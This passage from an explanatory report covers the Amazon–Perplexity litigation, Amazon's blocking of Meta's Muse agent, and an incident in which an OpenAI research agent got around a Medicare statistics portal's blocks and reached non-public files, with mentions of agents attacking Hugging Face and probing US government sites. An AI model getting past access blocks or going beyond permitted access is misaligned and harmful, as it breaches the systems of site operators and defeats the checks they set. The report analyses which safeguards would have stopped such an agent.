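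Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied more on its terms. On 20 September it began to block Muse, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Amazon also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords, but also says that it does store them.

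Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day and accused the company of misleading the appeals court. The district judge has since dismissed part of the complaint. Eslinger reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) that the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads can proceed. If the assistant works differently on those devices, the appeals court's reasoning may not apply to them. No court has finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law or whether a site's terms can override the user's permission.

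### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines visited a portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first used the portal normally, but when the portal blocked its access to certain information, it got around the restrictions and reached both public and non-public files. The case involved no customer and no shared password.

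Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks had clearly meant "no" to the agent. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent's response was like climbing a fence but called the impact relatively minor. The portal was an old system separate from Medicare's main ones, and the government found no sign of a wider breach.

OpenAI gave a broadly similar account. It said its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. OpenAI also reported activity on several other Australian government sites. Albanese named three that its models may have visited, and Marles said those visits appeared entirely normal.

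OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident. Albanese criticized the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI may not have known about the incident for that whole time. It found the breach in a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The government had not detected the breach either, and its investigation will examine why. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays in Canberra too.

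According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government sites, and it paused training of its latest models within hours. This may have been less serious than the Australian case, since probing a site doesn't necessarily mean getting in.

### Whether product limits applied

The limits in OpenAI's consumer products probably didn't apply to the Medicare run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls the system a research model, and Information Age describes research by OpenAI itself, not a task for a ChatGPT customer. Without a customer, nobody was there to keep watch or approve an action. OpenAI didn't say in its statement what other controls were active. The pause in training after the disclosure about US sites suggests, but doesn't prove, that those agents were also part of OpenAI's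 internal work.

Most of the product limits would have done little in Australia. Watch mode covered email and financial sites, and OpenAI never gave government sites as an example. ChatGPT's cloud browser requires the user's approval before it opens a new site, but a user who wanted figures on medicine spending would have had good reason to approve a Medicare statistics portal. Even Anthropic's 2024 measure to steer Claude away from government websites would have helped only by keeping the agent off a site with a legitimate use.

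The agent needed a limit on what it did after the portal blocked it. OpenAI's developer guide has a rule for similar situations, which requires the agent to hand over to the user if the next step is to get past a paywall or a browser security warning. An agent that applied the same principle to the portal would have stopped and reported that the data wasn't available.
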